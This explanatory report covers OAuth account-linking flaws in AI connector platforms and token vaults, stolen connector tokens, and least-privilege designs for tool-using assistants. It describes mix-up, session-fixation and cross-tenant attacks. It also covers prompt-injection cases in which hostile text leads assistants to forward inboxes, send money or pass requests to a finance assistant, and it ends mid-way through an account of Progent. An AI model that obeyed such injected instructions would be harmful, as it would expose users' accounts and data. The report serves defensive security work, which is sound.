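*Back to the Future*, a Black Hat conference talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes what a platform stores for each connection: an identifier, the user, the assistant, the tool and the token. When an assistant asks to read a mailbox, the platform finds the matching record and attaches its token. The mail provider checks only that the token is valid. If the platform has stored a user's token under a stranger's name, the stranger can read that user's mail.

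End-user credentials depend on this record too, because the platform has no other way to tell whose account is behind a connection.

### One client for many services

In OAuth, the client is the software that obtains tokens, and the authorisation server is the sign-in server that issues them. The sign-in server usually belongs to a large, well-known company, and smaller programs register with it as clients. For example, when a website offers "Sign in with Google", the website is the client. Its developers choose a few sign-in companies they trust, so an attacker would have to break into one of those companies to control a sign-in server.

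Luo and colleagues' study of integration platforms explains that a connector platform reverses this. Microsoft or Google runs the client, which serves hundreds or thousands of connectors, and each connector's developer tells the platform which sign-in server to use. On a platform with an open marketplace, anyone can develop a connector. The platform may review a connector before publishing it, but the reviewers can't see inside the developer's server, which the developer could keep harmless during the review and change afterwards. Some platforms also let people share a connector privately without any review.

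Researchers had known since about 2015 that a client using several sign-in servers might mistake one for another, a problem they called a mix-up attack. The attack seemed largely theoretical because it required one of the trusted servers to be malicious, but open marketplaces made that condition easy to meet.

### Mixing up two connectors

Luo and colleagues found two practical versions. In a cross-app account takeover, the victim starts to link a malicious connector, and the attacker's sign-in server redirects the victim's browser to a genuine service, such as Dropbox. That service recognises the platform and issues a temporary authorisation code for the victim's account. The platform still treats this as linking the malicious connector, so it sends the code to the attacker. The attacker can then get the platform to redeem the code for a connection in the attacker's name.

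The victim may not see a request for approval, because many services skip that page for a client the user has approved before.

Cross-app request forgery works in the other direction and connects the victim's platform account to the attacker's account in the service. If the victim has a workflow that saves email attachments to Dropbox, it will start saving them in the attacker's Dropbox.

OAuth's state parameter is a defence in which the platform issues an unpredictable value at the start of linking and checks that the same value comes back at the end. This lets the platform confirm that the same browser started and finished the process, but not which service issued the code. One large language-model platform in the study had no state parameter. Its engineers added one after the researchers' first report, but the platform remained vulnerable to request forgery until they made a second fix.

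The researchers collected 24 mainstream platforms, set aside six that were closed to outside developers, and tested the other 18. They found 16 vulnerable:

| Type of platform | Tested | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow automation | 6 | 4 |
| Virtual assistants | 8 | 8 |
| Smart homes | 4 | 4 |

Eleven platforms were vulnerable to account takeover and five to request forgery. On nine of them, the victim only had to click a link. The two that passed, Zapier and IFTTT, gave each connector its own return address, where the browser goes after sign-in, and checked that the address belonged to the connector the user had chosen.

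The researchers selected popular platforms with open marketplaces, so the result provides little evidence about closed ones. They also examined four open-source workflow platforms, including n8n and Nango, and none had the necessary check. Other companies build products on this software and can inherit the flaw. The researchers used their own test accounts and reported no real victims.

### One click in Power Automate

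The most serious case was in Microsoft Power Automate. An attacker could take over a victim's account in more than 50 Microsoft applications, read their Outlook email, or retrieve passwords and keys from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The victim only had to click a link while signed in to a Microsoft account, even if they had never used Power Automate. Microsoft's own applications were set to trust the platform, so users saw no consent page, and the attacker could skip the only other page, where users choose an account. The flaw received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

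Microsoft said that it "ripped apart, rearchitected the whole connectors ecosystem" in response. The basic fix gives each connector a unique return address and stops the linking process if that address doesn't match the connector the user chose. Deploying it was slow because many connectors shared one address, and each developer had to register a new one with the service behind their connector. An overnight change would have broken every connector whose new address hadn't been registered.

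Microsoft began notifying affected customers on 17 November 2023. Its advisory, Microsoft (2023), later set a deadline of 29 March 2024 for custom connectors to switch. In the meantime, Microsoft showed users an extra consent screen, which helped only if they recognised and refused a malicious connector.

By November 2024, the researchers had informed all 16 vendors. Eleven had replied and nine had patched their platforms, but three of those nine had only added a consent screen.

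### How token vaults divide the work

Power Automate manages tokens for its own users. Companies that build assistants also need to manage their users' tokens, and many now use a token vault, which acts as the OAuth client for all the companies it serves. For each connection, the assistant stores only an identifier, which is not secret. It uses a separate key to prove which developer it belongs to. The vault then either returns the access token or makes the API call itself.

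OAuth is easy to get wrong, and a vault's vendor can fix a mistake once for all its customers. But using a vault also splits the client's job between two companies in a way the OAuth standards don't cover. The assistant's software identifies the signed-in user, but the token goes to the vault, and each vendor has had to invent its own way of matching the token to the user.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* that this matching often failed. They identified 40 vendors, including makers of ordinary apps, integration platforms and systems for AI assistants, that were open to an attack they call cross-user session fixation. The attacker starts linking a service to their own account, then sends the resulting approval link to somebody else. If the victim opens it and approves, the vault stores the victim's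 token in the attacker's connection. If the victim has approved the same client before, opening the link may be enough. A careful victim may notice nothing wrong, because the link leads to the service's real website.

Websites normally prevent session fixation by issuing a new session identifier when someone logs in. That doesn't help here, because the attacker was logged in from the start.

The researchers also built a scanner for Android apps and checked its results by hand. Of 27 apps they confirmed had account linking, 23 were vulnerable. The scanner caught 20 of these and raised no false alarms.

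### Why PKCE doesn't help

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) is a standard OAuth defence. The client commits to a secret when it sends the user to sign in, then reveals the secret when it redeems the authorization code. This shows that both requests belong to the same linking process, but PKCE does not check who started that process. The check therefore passes in session fixation, where the victim completes a process the attacker started.

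The state parameter fails for a similar reason. It comes back intact and correctly identifies a linking session, but the session is the attacker's.

PKCE doesn't stop cross-app takeover either. The malicious sign-in server handles the victim's request before the genuine service does, so it can replace the request's PKCE commitment with one from the attacker's own session. The stolen code then passes the PKCE check when the attacker uses it.

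### Crossing from one customer to another

A tenant is one customer of a shared service, which should keep each customer's data separate. Luo and colleagues found that eight token-vault providers did not fully separate their tenants.

One problem was a cross-tenant version of account takeover. A company might allow only connectors it has checked, but any developer can become another tenant of the same vault and add a malicious connector. If the vault uses one return address for all its tenants, it can't detect when a code meant for the company's connector is going to the malicious one.

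In their Black Hat talk, the researchers demonstrated a flaw of this kind in Copilot Studio. The victim's company had restricted its assistant to its own staff. After an employee clicked a link, the attacker could sign in to the assistant as that employee and use the data and connectors available to her there. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below critical, and fixed it.

The other problem is that a user's consent to one assistant can extend to others. A vault may register with Dropbox once and use that registration for every assistant it serves, so Dropbox treats them all as one client. Once a user approves one assistant, a malicious assistant on the same vault can get access to her files without asking her.

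| Attack | What the platform fails to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-app account takeover | Which connector the code belongs to | Attacker controls the victim's account in a service |
| Cross-app request forgery | Which connector the code belongs to | Victim's data goes to the attacker's account |
| Cross-user session fixation | Whether the same user started and finished | Attacker controls the victim's account in a service |
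| Cross-tenant account takeover | Which tenant's connector the code belongs to | Attacker controls an account linked through another company |
| Shared consent | Which assistant the user approved | Malicious assistant reuses an earlier approval |

Identity errors can also occur outside account linking. WorkOS describes a 2026 flaw in n8n, which could accept sign-in tokens from more than one issuer. n8n checked that a token was genuine but then matched its user name against accounts belonging to a different issuer, so someone with a valid token from one issuer could log in as a user of another. An AI system for security testing found the flaw, and n8n released a fix on 24 June.

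### How Amazon and Microsoft check the user

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running AI assistants, had both the cross-user and the cross-tenant flaw. AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* describes the fix for the cross-user flaw. After the user consents, the vault sends the browser to a page run by the assistant's developer, which checks whether the person signed in is the one who started the process. The vault fetches the token only if the page confirms the match. Each approval link expires after 10 minutes.

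For the cross-tenant flaw, Amazon gave each connector a unique return address and began checking that it matched.

An attacker would deliberately send the authorization URL to another user, so AWS understates the danger when it tells developers that a user "may accidentally" do so. Developers need to understand this risk because they are responsible for the identity check. AWS's toolkit performs the check while they test on their own computers, but they have to build and host the page for it themselves once the assistant goes live.

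Some programs can't run the check, including AI coding tools that can't show a consent page. In September 2026, Amazon introduced a ready-made web portal for these programs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now offers a managed consent portal* (2026). Users can grant access there before they start work and see which services they have connected.

Chat programs have a related problem, because a browser can open Slack or Telegram but can't easily return to a particular assistant's conversation with proof of who is signed in. Copilot Studio works around this by showing a code in the browser for the user to copy into the chat. This stops the simple version of the attack, though an attacker might still persuade a victim to pass on the code. Luo and colleagues recommend that chat programs eventually do the check automatically.

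A badly built check can also create a new vulnerability. Microsoft warned about session fixation in one of its token services in 2018 and protected the service by sending the browser back for an identity check. However, Luo and colleagues found that attackers could change where the browser went, in both Power Automate and a related Azure product, so that the authorisation code leaked to a page they could read. In Power Automate, this was enough to steal a victim's Outlook email. Microsoft rated one of the two flaws critical and has fixed both.

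### A proposed standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is working on guidance for all these attacks. Its OAuth working group posted the first version on 1 December 2025, according to IETF's *I-D Action* (2025). Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) published a revised draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, in July. Two of its four authors, Luo and Fung, also worked on the studies of connector platforms, so the vendors' patches independently confirm those studies' findings but the draft does not.

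The draft would require three things:

- A client must give each connector a unique return address and stop if it doesn't match the connector the user chose. Where tenants could have connectors with the same name, the address must identify the tenant too.
- The user who starts linking an account must be the one who finishes.
- A vault that serves separate companies must either register each one individually with every service, or show its own consent screen naming the company that wants access.

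If a company registers separately for each service, users see at most one screen, but a company with 20 connected services would have to register 20 times. Showing a screen from the vault avoids that work, but users may face two requests in a row, one from the vault and one from the service.

OAuth already had a defence against mix-up attacks, which was to have each sign-in server return a name that identifies it. Luo and colleagues argue that this defence suits connector platforms poorly because an official Dropbox connector and a custom one may use the same sign-in server, so the server's name doesn't show which connector is involved. The platform would also need a trustworthy source for each server's name, and most platforms instead rely on details that developers enter by hand. Checking return addresses avoids both problems and doesn't require the thousands of connected services to change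 their software.

The draft is unfinished, and even a final version would be guidance that vendors could ignore. Luo told the working group that the document would supplement the existing security advice rather than replace it.

### When someone steals the stored tokens

These repairs help a platform store each token under the right account, but they offer no protection if an intruder copies the stored tokens.

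That happened in 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat product for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce and other services, so Drift's owner, the sales-software firm Salesloft, held tokens for those services. Salesloft later reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the intruder used tokens from Drift against Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Because the tokens were valid, the intruder could request records and export them in bulk without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. The intruder then searched the records for passwords and for keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud. Google said it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked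 Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Cloudflare, an internet security and network services company, was one of the victims. It handled customer support in Salesforce, and the intruder took the text of its support cases, including anything customers had pasted into them. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

The breadth of the tokens determined how much the intruder could take. Fernandes and colleagues had warned about IFTTT that a token thief is not confined to the actions a product offers. A therefore drops out of the formula for effective permissions, and the thief can do everything that the account and the token's scopes allow. Cloudflare's connection could read years of support correspondence, which a chat product that collects sales enquiries has little need for.

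Drift's connection to Google email shows the effect of a narrower grant. The intruder used stolen tokens there too, but Google said the intruder could reach only the few mailboxes that users had specifically linked to Drift, not others in the same companies.

A service can also limit where a token works. Okta, which sells sign-in software, reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce system. The token was genuine and still carried all its permissions, but the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

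## How should privilege be scoped for AI actions?

Okta's address rule blocked the use of a stolen token without changing the token's permissions. Companies can limit an assistant's authority in many places besides the token, and one limit often stops what another lets through.

### Where a company can narrow authority

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that least privilege has to apply at several levels. For example, hiding a dangerous action from the model does not protect against a harmless-looking action that accepts dangerous inputs.

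The account's permissions set the outer limit on the assistant's access. If the account can read 200 records, the assistant can't read any others, whatever the model outputs, and the limit holds even if somebody steals the token. But companies give accounts enough rights for a whole job, so when a ticket concerns only one record, the assistant can still read the other 199.

A token's scopes can block a whole kind of operation, such as editing, even when the account has the right to perform it. The limit still applies if the token is stolen. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which files matter, who may receive their contents, how many calls are reasonable or when the task ends. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request permission for a particular transaction, but the service has to support it.

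A model can't choose an action it isn't offered, and the software can change which actions it offers during a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design in which a model writes a complete plan before it reads any outside text. The software then offers only the action that the current step needs. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the email action isn't available during the calculation. Hostile text can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the data passed between steps. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive, so whoever controls the web page can influence the email.

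Limits on arguments control what a permitted action can do. Ordinary code can restrict an email to a preset recipient, or a lookup to the customer who sent the ticket. Such a limit would have protected Tymshare's billing file. Free text is harder to restrict because code can't easily check whether a message reveals something the recipient shouldn't know.

Software can also filter the data an action returns. Looking up a customer's phone number doesn't require their payment history, and the model can't leak a field it never received. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which each task gets a new assistant that knows nothing about the user and must request every piece of personal information through a filter. However, filtering doesn't prevent an assistant from making harmful changes, and it can miss what several results reveal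 together. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that infers a relationship from a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, even though none of them discloses it separately.

When an assistant passes work to another, it can pass on less authority than it has. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant asked by a user to summarise invoices. It reads a hostile message and passes the message's request to a finance assistant without the task's read-only restriction. The payment system accepts the finance assistant's valid credential. Narrower delegation would have blocked the payment, but it wouldn't have stopped a false figure in the summary from misleading whoever relied on it.

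The last limit is time. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman proposes single-purpose tokens that last 60 seconds. Short lifetimes help most against theft, since a stolen token soon stops working. They help less against a bad decision by the model, because it can do serious damage within a minute (the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds).

All these limits have to operate outside the model, because a model may not follow its instructions. A check close to the model can use the whole conversation, but a program can bypass it by calling the service through another route. The target service can check every request it receives, but it usually knows only the account and the operation. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

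### Requiring the rights of both caller and assistant

The formula for effective permissions has so far contained one account, h, whose rights may be far broader than the task needs even when it belongs to the caller. A stricter rule permits an action only if both the caller u and the assistant a have the right to perform it:

E = P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ S ∩ A

P(a) is everything the company allows this assistant to do, whoever is using it. E now lies within P(u), so callers can't use the assistant to gain access they don't already have. E also lies within P(a), so a caller with broad permissions doesn't pass all of them to the assistant.

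Suppose the company allows the help desk assistant to read and edit 5,000 customer records, including the 200 that the new colleague can read. When he uses the assistant, it can still read only those 200 records and edit none. When the maker uses it, it can read and edit all 5,000, which gives it 10,000 permissions instead of her 100,000.

The task narrows this further. If T is the set of permissions that the task requires, the assistant should have only

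E ∩ T

For a question about one customer's phone number, T contains a single permission. But somebody has to specify T, and an instruction such as "triage these tickets" describes a goal without listing operations or records. The maker of a narrow assistant can do this in advance, but for a general assistant, software would have to work out T from each request, as several research systems try to do.

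The rule has two important exceptions. P(u) would have been empty for the locked-out users of Meta's support tool, and an unattended assistant has no caller. In both cases the company has to replace P(u) with some other limit.

The formula also judges each action separately. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but an assistant that does one after the other may leak the file. A rule that blocks outgoing messages once the assistant has read confidential data would address this, but the software then has to track what the assistant has read. Hartman makes the related point that an assistant with a narrow credential for each of ten services may still have more total access than any service account the company would normally create.

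### A token that names two parties

To apply this rule, a target service must be able to identify both the caller and the assistant that is acting. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to do this, much like Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. The assistant's software sends the caller's token to the sign-in server and can add a token that represents the assistant. The server returns a new token for the service and scopes the software requested.

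The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the caller, so the service can't tell the assistant from the person. Under delegation, the token also contains an "act" claim, a field that identifies the party acting for the caller. A token for the help desk assistant might contain:

| Field | Value | What it allows the database to do |
|---|---|---|
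| Subject | New colleague | Apply his rights |
| Actor | Help desk assistant | Apply the assistant's limits and log its name |
| Audience | Customer database | Reject tokens meant for other services |
| Scope | Read customer records | Refuse edits |
| Expiry | One minute from now | Refuse later requests |

The caller's original token can contain another field, "may_act", which names a party allowed to act on the caller's behalf. The sign-in server can use this field to refuse requests from any other assistant.

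Naming both parties doesn't by itself enforce the intersection rule. A database could read the subject, apply the colleague's rights and ignore the actor. The company has to configure the database to check P(a) as well, or have the sign-in server issue narrower scopes to that assistant.

If a staff assistant passes a question to a records assistant, the token can list both, one inside the other. But under the standard, the database must ignore every actor except the current one when it decides whether to allow the request, so the sign-in server has to apply the staff assistant's limits when it issues the token. The list of earlier actors is also weak evidence for an investigator, because the standard doesn't protect each step separately against falsification, according to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*.

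Careless requests can undo much of the benefit. Jones and colleagues explain that a token covers every requested scope at every requested service. A single request for three scopes at four services therefore covers 12 combinations, some of which the software may never need. An exchanged token can also remain valid after the token it came from is withdrawn, because the standard doesn't automatically cancel both.

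### Separate identities for assistants

P(a) requires an identity that belongs to one assistant. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and comparable products from other cloud companies can provide one. Surapani and colleagues examined the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and found that they can restrict which kinds of tool an assistant uses. However, the target service receives the assistant's identity without the authority that a person delegated to it, so these systems supply P(a) but not P(u).

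Copilot Studio has a different gap, because the Entra identity it creates for an assistant doesn't limit which records the assistant can open. To make P(a) cover 5,000 records instead of 50,000, a maker has to set that limit in the database or in software placed in front of it.

### What MCP requires

An MCP server often has to call another service. For example, the help desk assistant might call an MCP server that looks up customers in the database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the assistant. The server must accept only tokens issued for its own use, and must call the database with a separate token from the database's sign-in server.

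The ban on forwarding tokens matters because forwarding would require services to accept tokens meant for other services. An attacker who took over a minor MCP server could then use its callers' tokens on other services. To prevent this, software requesting a token must name the MCP server that the token is for, although the restriction works fully only if the sign-in server supports it.

The ban doesn't settle whose rights the separate token should carry. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026) notes that the protocol leaves that choice to the server's developer. The developer could use token exchange to preserve the caller's identity, or call the database with a shared service account that can read all 50,000 records. The shared account would comply with the ban but still create a confused deputy.

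Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends least privilege for scopes. A server should tell the assistant's software which scopes an operation needs, and the software should request only those. If the server doesn't specify them, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a careless developer could include them all.

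Scopes also accumulate. When an operation needs a scope that the token lacks, the software requests a new token with the old scopes and the new one. If C is the set of scopes that the latest operation requires, then

S(new) = S(old) ∪ C

where ∪ combines the two sets. An assistant that starts by reading files and later has to write one keeps both permissions, even if its next task is only to read. The designers had a practical reason for this, since a token without the old scopes would cause repeated interruptions. But after a long session, the token may carry every scope that any of the tasks needed. Starting each task with a new, narrow token would avoid this at the cost of more requests.

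Authorisation remains optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and have none. Programs that run on the user's own computer should normally take their credentials from that computer's settings instead of using this process. (The July revision also requires software to check the name of the sign-in server when the server supplies one. This is the defence against mix-up attacks that Luo and colleagues considered poorly suited to connector platforms.)

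### Cross App Access

Ordinary account linking asks each employee to connect each service. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* warns that administrators often can't see these connections, and that some rely on passwords or keys written into the software. Cross App Access moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to all their work applications. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, set out the exchange behind it:

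1. An employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider.
2. The assistant's software asks the identity provider for a grant to use, say, the ticket system on the employee's behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and returns a signed grant that names the employee, the assistant's software and the ticket system's sign-in server.
4. The assistant's software presents the grant to that sign-in server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.

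The employee sees no approval screen for the ticket system. The identity provider controls whether the assistant may connect, but the ticket system still controls which scopes are granted.

MCP has adopted this method as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. MCP's maintainers summarize the benefit as "Authorize once, inherit everywhere". As with the Claude connectors described earlier, employees get access through their existing groups and roles. The method also makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work assistant by mistake. Because employees no longer have to open and approve a link for each service, it should also prevent the session-fixation attacks that Luo and colleagues described.

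The slogan also shows the approach's limit. Employees' groups and roles reflect their jobs, so the assistant may still inherit far more access than its task requires. Cross App Access lets administrators control which connections exist and helps establish P(u), but it doesn't define T. A company still has to restrict scopes and actions after approving a connection.

### What companies could use by late 2026

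These mechanisms are at very different stages, and some of the newer ones depend on drafts that could still change.

| Mechanism | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | One token that can name both caller and assistant | Approved internet standard |
| MCP authorisation rules | Tokens for one server only | In the revision of 28 July 2026, but optional |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Central approval of connections | Stable MCP extension since June 2026 |
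| Identity-assertion grant | The exchange behind Cross App Access | IETF working-group draft, version of May 2026 |
| Entra Agent ID | A separate identity for each assistant | Generally available, with Copilot Studio's automatic identities in preview |

Products that support the extension can be unfinished even if the extension itself is stable. The protocol's maintainers list Atlassian, which makes Jira, among the companies whose servers support the extension, but Atlassian describes its feature as a private beta. Okta was the first identity provider to take part. Auth0, which sells sign-in tools to developers, offers only early access for applications that request data. The identity-assertion grant also builds on a more general draft, and the IETF (2026) invited final comments on that draft until 11 May.

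No established standard yet gives assistants a consistent label across all the kinds of token they use. McGuinness (2026) proposed one in April in an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. Until vendors agree on a format, a company may have to configure each service separately to recognise that an assistant is acting for someone.

### Where official recommendations differ

Public bodies broadly agree on least privilege but apply it in different places. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends restricting the tools available to each assistant. The country's cybersecurity agency likewise wants companies to tailor privileges to each assistant in a system. These limits stay the same from one task to the next, which makes them easy to review but unable to adapt to the needs of a particular task.

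OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts more weight on checks while an assistant is running. It recommends checking access before each tool call, limiting how often the assistant can call tools, and looking for attempts to get around the restrictions. A rate limit would have helped in the McKinsey replica, where the assistant would presumably have kept answering an attacker's emails.

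A blunter rule, from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is that assistants should not use administrator privileges at all. That would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which the assistants acted with an administrator's rights. But it would also rule out using assistants for much of administrators' work, and an account without administrator rights may still be able to read every customer record.

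The US standards agency, NIST, has been less prescriptive. In its work on tool use, it suggests several levels of trust, depending on how a company deploys an assistant. Hartman reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre listed OAuth among the standards under consideration for identifying assistants in a February 2026 concept paper. NIST was therefore still comparing methods that some vendors were already selling.

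A company can combine most of this advice by using fixed limits for each assistant to set P(a) and checks at run time to enforce T within P(a).

### A redesigned help desk assistant

In the original design, every request runs under the maker's account, all 12 actions are on, and one ticket can reach 100,000 permissions on customer records. The assistant really has three jobs. It looks up the customer who sent a ticket, corrects that customer's contact details, and sorts new tickets when nobody is there. The redesign gives each job its own connection and a single action:

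| | Lookup | Correction | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when | An employee opens a ticket | An employee requests a change | A ticket arrives |
| Whose rights apply | Those shared by caller and assistant | Those shared by caller and assistant | A background identity's |
| Scope | Read customers | Edit customers | Label tickets |
| Fixed by ordinary code | Customer and fields returned | Customer and field to change | Ticket |
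| Chosen by the model | Whether to look up | New value | One of eight labels |
| Human approval | No | Yes | No |

The code identifies the customer from the ticket's sender, as the fixed workflow did, so the model can't look up another customer. A lookup returns the customer's name, contact details and contract number, but no payment history. Lookups and corrections use separate connections, so no token with edit access exists while the assistant is only answering a question. The company can also switch off corrections without interrupting lookups.

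The sorting job doesn't need access to customer records. Its trigger delivers the text of the new ticket, and its background identity can only attach a label. Because the model has to pick from eight labels, it can't write private data into the ticket for the sender to read, which is how the data leaked in the Supabase demonstration.

The assistant can draft an email reply, but it has no action for sending email. The employee sends the reply, because nobody can take back a message once a customer has received it. The assistant also has no action for deleting records or editing several at once, so an employee who needs to do either has to use the customer database directly.

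The number of permissions on customer records that a single ticket can put to use falls as follows:

| Design | New colleague uses it | Maker uses it | Nobody is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the maker's credentials | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| End-user credentials only | 200 | 100,000 | Can't run |
| Rights of both caller and assistant | 200 | 10,000 | Can't run |
| Full redesign | 1 | 2 | 0 |

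The maker's two permissions in the last row let her read one record and, after approval, edit it. When she uses the assistant, allowing only actions that both she and the assistant have rights to perform removes 90,000 permissions, and limiting access to one customer cuts the remaining 10,000 to 2. For the new colleague, most of the reduction comes from switching to his own credentials.

A thief who steals a lookup token can ignore both the assistant's fixed arguments and its list of actions. The thief could read 200 records with the new colleague's token, or read 5,000 but edit none with the maker's. If these tokens last one minute, the thief also has little time to use them. With a token stolen from the original design, the thief could read and edit all 50,000 records.

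The redesign still has weaknesses. An attacker who forges a customer's email address could make the assistant open that customer's record, although only the employee would see the result. An attacker could also write a ticket that gets labelled urgent. The chat window must not load outside links automatically, or data could leave by the route that EchoLeak used. Employees also lose the useful ability to ask the assistant which other customers have reported the same fault. The maker could add an action that returns only the number of similar tickets.

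### Services with only coarse scopes

Many services don't offer a scope as narrow as "read customers", so the company can't shrink S, but it can shrink the other sets. It can create an account with fewer rights in the service. It can also put a gateway in front of the service. The gateway keeps the broad token and accepts only certain requests. Microsoft's secure implicit connections work on this principle.

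The broad token still exists, however, so the gateway becomes a more attractive target. Hartman describes how attackers in March 2026 compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach AI models and that stores their keys. The attackers collected credentials that affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

Hartman's proposed credential broker is meant to reduce this danger by separating the approval of requests from the issuing of tokens. The part that decides whether to approve a request holds no credentials, so breaking into it wouldn't reveal any. The part that issues tokens can't approve requests, but this gives weaker protection because an attacker who fully controls that part may not need an approval. The design is an early draft that Hartman submitted to the IETF himself.

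### People who approve without reading

Approval is a weak safeguard if an assistant asks for it constantly. The Agentic AI Foundation calls "consent fatigue", in which users approve requests blindly, a serious security risk. Zhang and colleagues write that people tend to reject or switch off security measures that get in their way.

It helps to ask for approval less often. Suppose the help desk handles 100 tickets a day and the assistant takes three actions on each. Approving every action would mean 300 prompts. If only corrections need approval, and five tickets have one correction each, there would be five prompts, which an employee can reasonably be expected to read. Surapani and colleagues suggest a similar division by risk, in which simple reads would need only a narrow token and a log entry, while payments, deletions, external messages and permission changes would need a person's approval.

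The prompt must also give the employee enough information to decide. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its arguments and the material that influenced the request, and letting the employee edit or narrow the request. For a correction, the employee should see the customer's name, the old and new values, and the ticket that led to the change. Ordinary code should build the prompt from the actual request, because a model that has followed a hostile instruction might describe the request misleadingly.

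Even a careful employee may not be able to tell whether a new email address belongs to the customer. A wrong address could let somebody take over the account, as in Meta's case, so the employee should confirm the change through the contact details already on file. It also matters who approves an action. In the travel-booking demonstration, the person using the assistant was the attacker and would have approved the free tour.

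A delay can sometimes replace an approval prompt. Railway now keeps deleted databases for 48 hours even when a program requests the deletion, which protects customers without relying on anyone's attention. This doesn't work for disclosures, because nobody can take information back once the recipient has read it.

### Work that runs when nobody is there

Unattended assistants need standing authority because no caller is present to delegate any, but a company can choose how much to grant. Jones and colleagues allow a sign-in server to issue a refresh token during a token exchange when software needs access after the user has left. The token preserves the user's identity, but it is also a long-lived credential with that user's rights. For work that isn't tied to a particular user, such as sorting tickets, a separate identity with one narrow permission is safer.

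A broker can keep standing authority away from the assistant. Hartman gives the example of an assistant that reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, creates a ticket when something looks wrong and notifies on-call staff. If the assistant stores credentials for all four services, one successful prompt injection can reach all of them. With a broker, it holds one token at a time and has to request the next.

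Hartman argues that an attacker couldn't move on to the other services because the tokens for them wouldn't exist yet. This is true of somebody who steals the current token, but an attacker who controls the assistant's decisions could make it request the next one. The assistant normally uses all four services, so the broker would have to detect something else unusual about the request. In Hartman's design, the broker compares each request with the assistant's usual behaviour, but it might not detect an attacker who asks for ordinary operations.

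Some jobs need more authority than a company should give an assistant running unattended. An overnight run could find 40 customer records with outdated addresses and prepare a correction for each without needing permission to apply them. An employee can review the list in the morning, and the assistant can then make the approved changes with that employee's rights. This delays the corrections by a few hours, which matters little for most address changes.

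## How well do systems that enforce narrower privileges work?

Researchers have built systems that, for each request, estimate T, the permissions the task needs, and use ordinary code to refuse everything else. In one benchmark, two of these systems cut successful attacks from about 40% to 1% or less. How they would perform in a company is far less clear, because the tests leave out much of what makes connectors risky.

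### The usual test

Both results come from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an assistant simulated tools for banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. While the assistant carries out a user's request, one of the tools returns text containing an injected instruction, for example to send money to the attacker. Testers record how often the assistant does what the attacker wanted and how often it completes the user's task. They need both figures because a system that refused every tool call would stop every attack but fail to complete the user's tasks.

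AgentDojo has 74 tools in all, while *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted between 32 and 247 API methods in each of ten real applications. AgentDojo's assistant also works for a single user, so the benchmark can't show whether a system stops a caller from borrowing a maker's permissions. It has no shared connections, coarse token scopes or records that only some employees may read. Its standard attacks are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it.

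### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary code to check every tool call the assistant makes against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the code refuses any call that no rule allows.

Nobody could write rules by hand for every possible request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in. Suppose a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

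1. The first rules allow only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow reading email, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so Progent applies it at once.
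4. The assistant reads 20 recent emails, one of which contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The assistant tries to send the email. No rule allows that tool, so Progent refuses the call and tells the assistant to continue with the user's task.
5. The assistant posts the summary to the user's Slack account. The tool and the recipient match a rule, so Progent allows the call.

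If T is the set of calls that the current rules allow, and T′ is the set that the proposed rules would allow, Progent applies the change automatically only when

T′ ⊆ T

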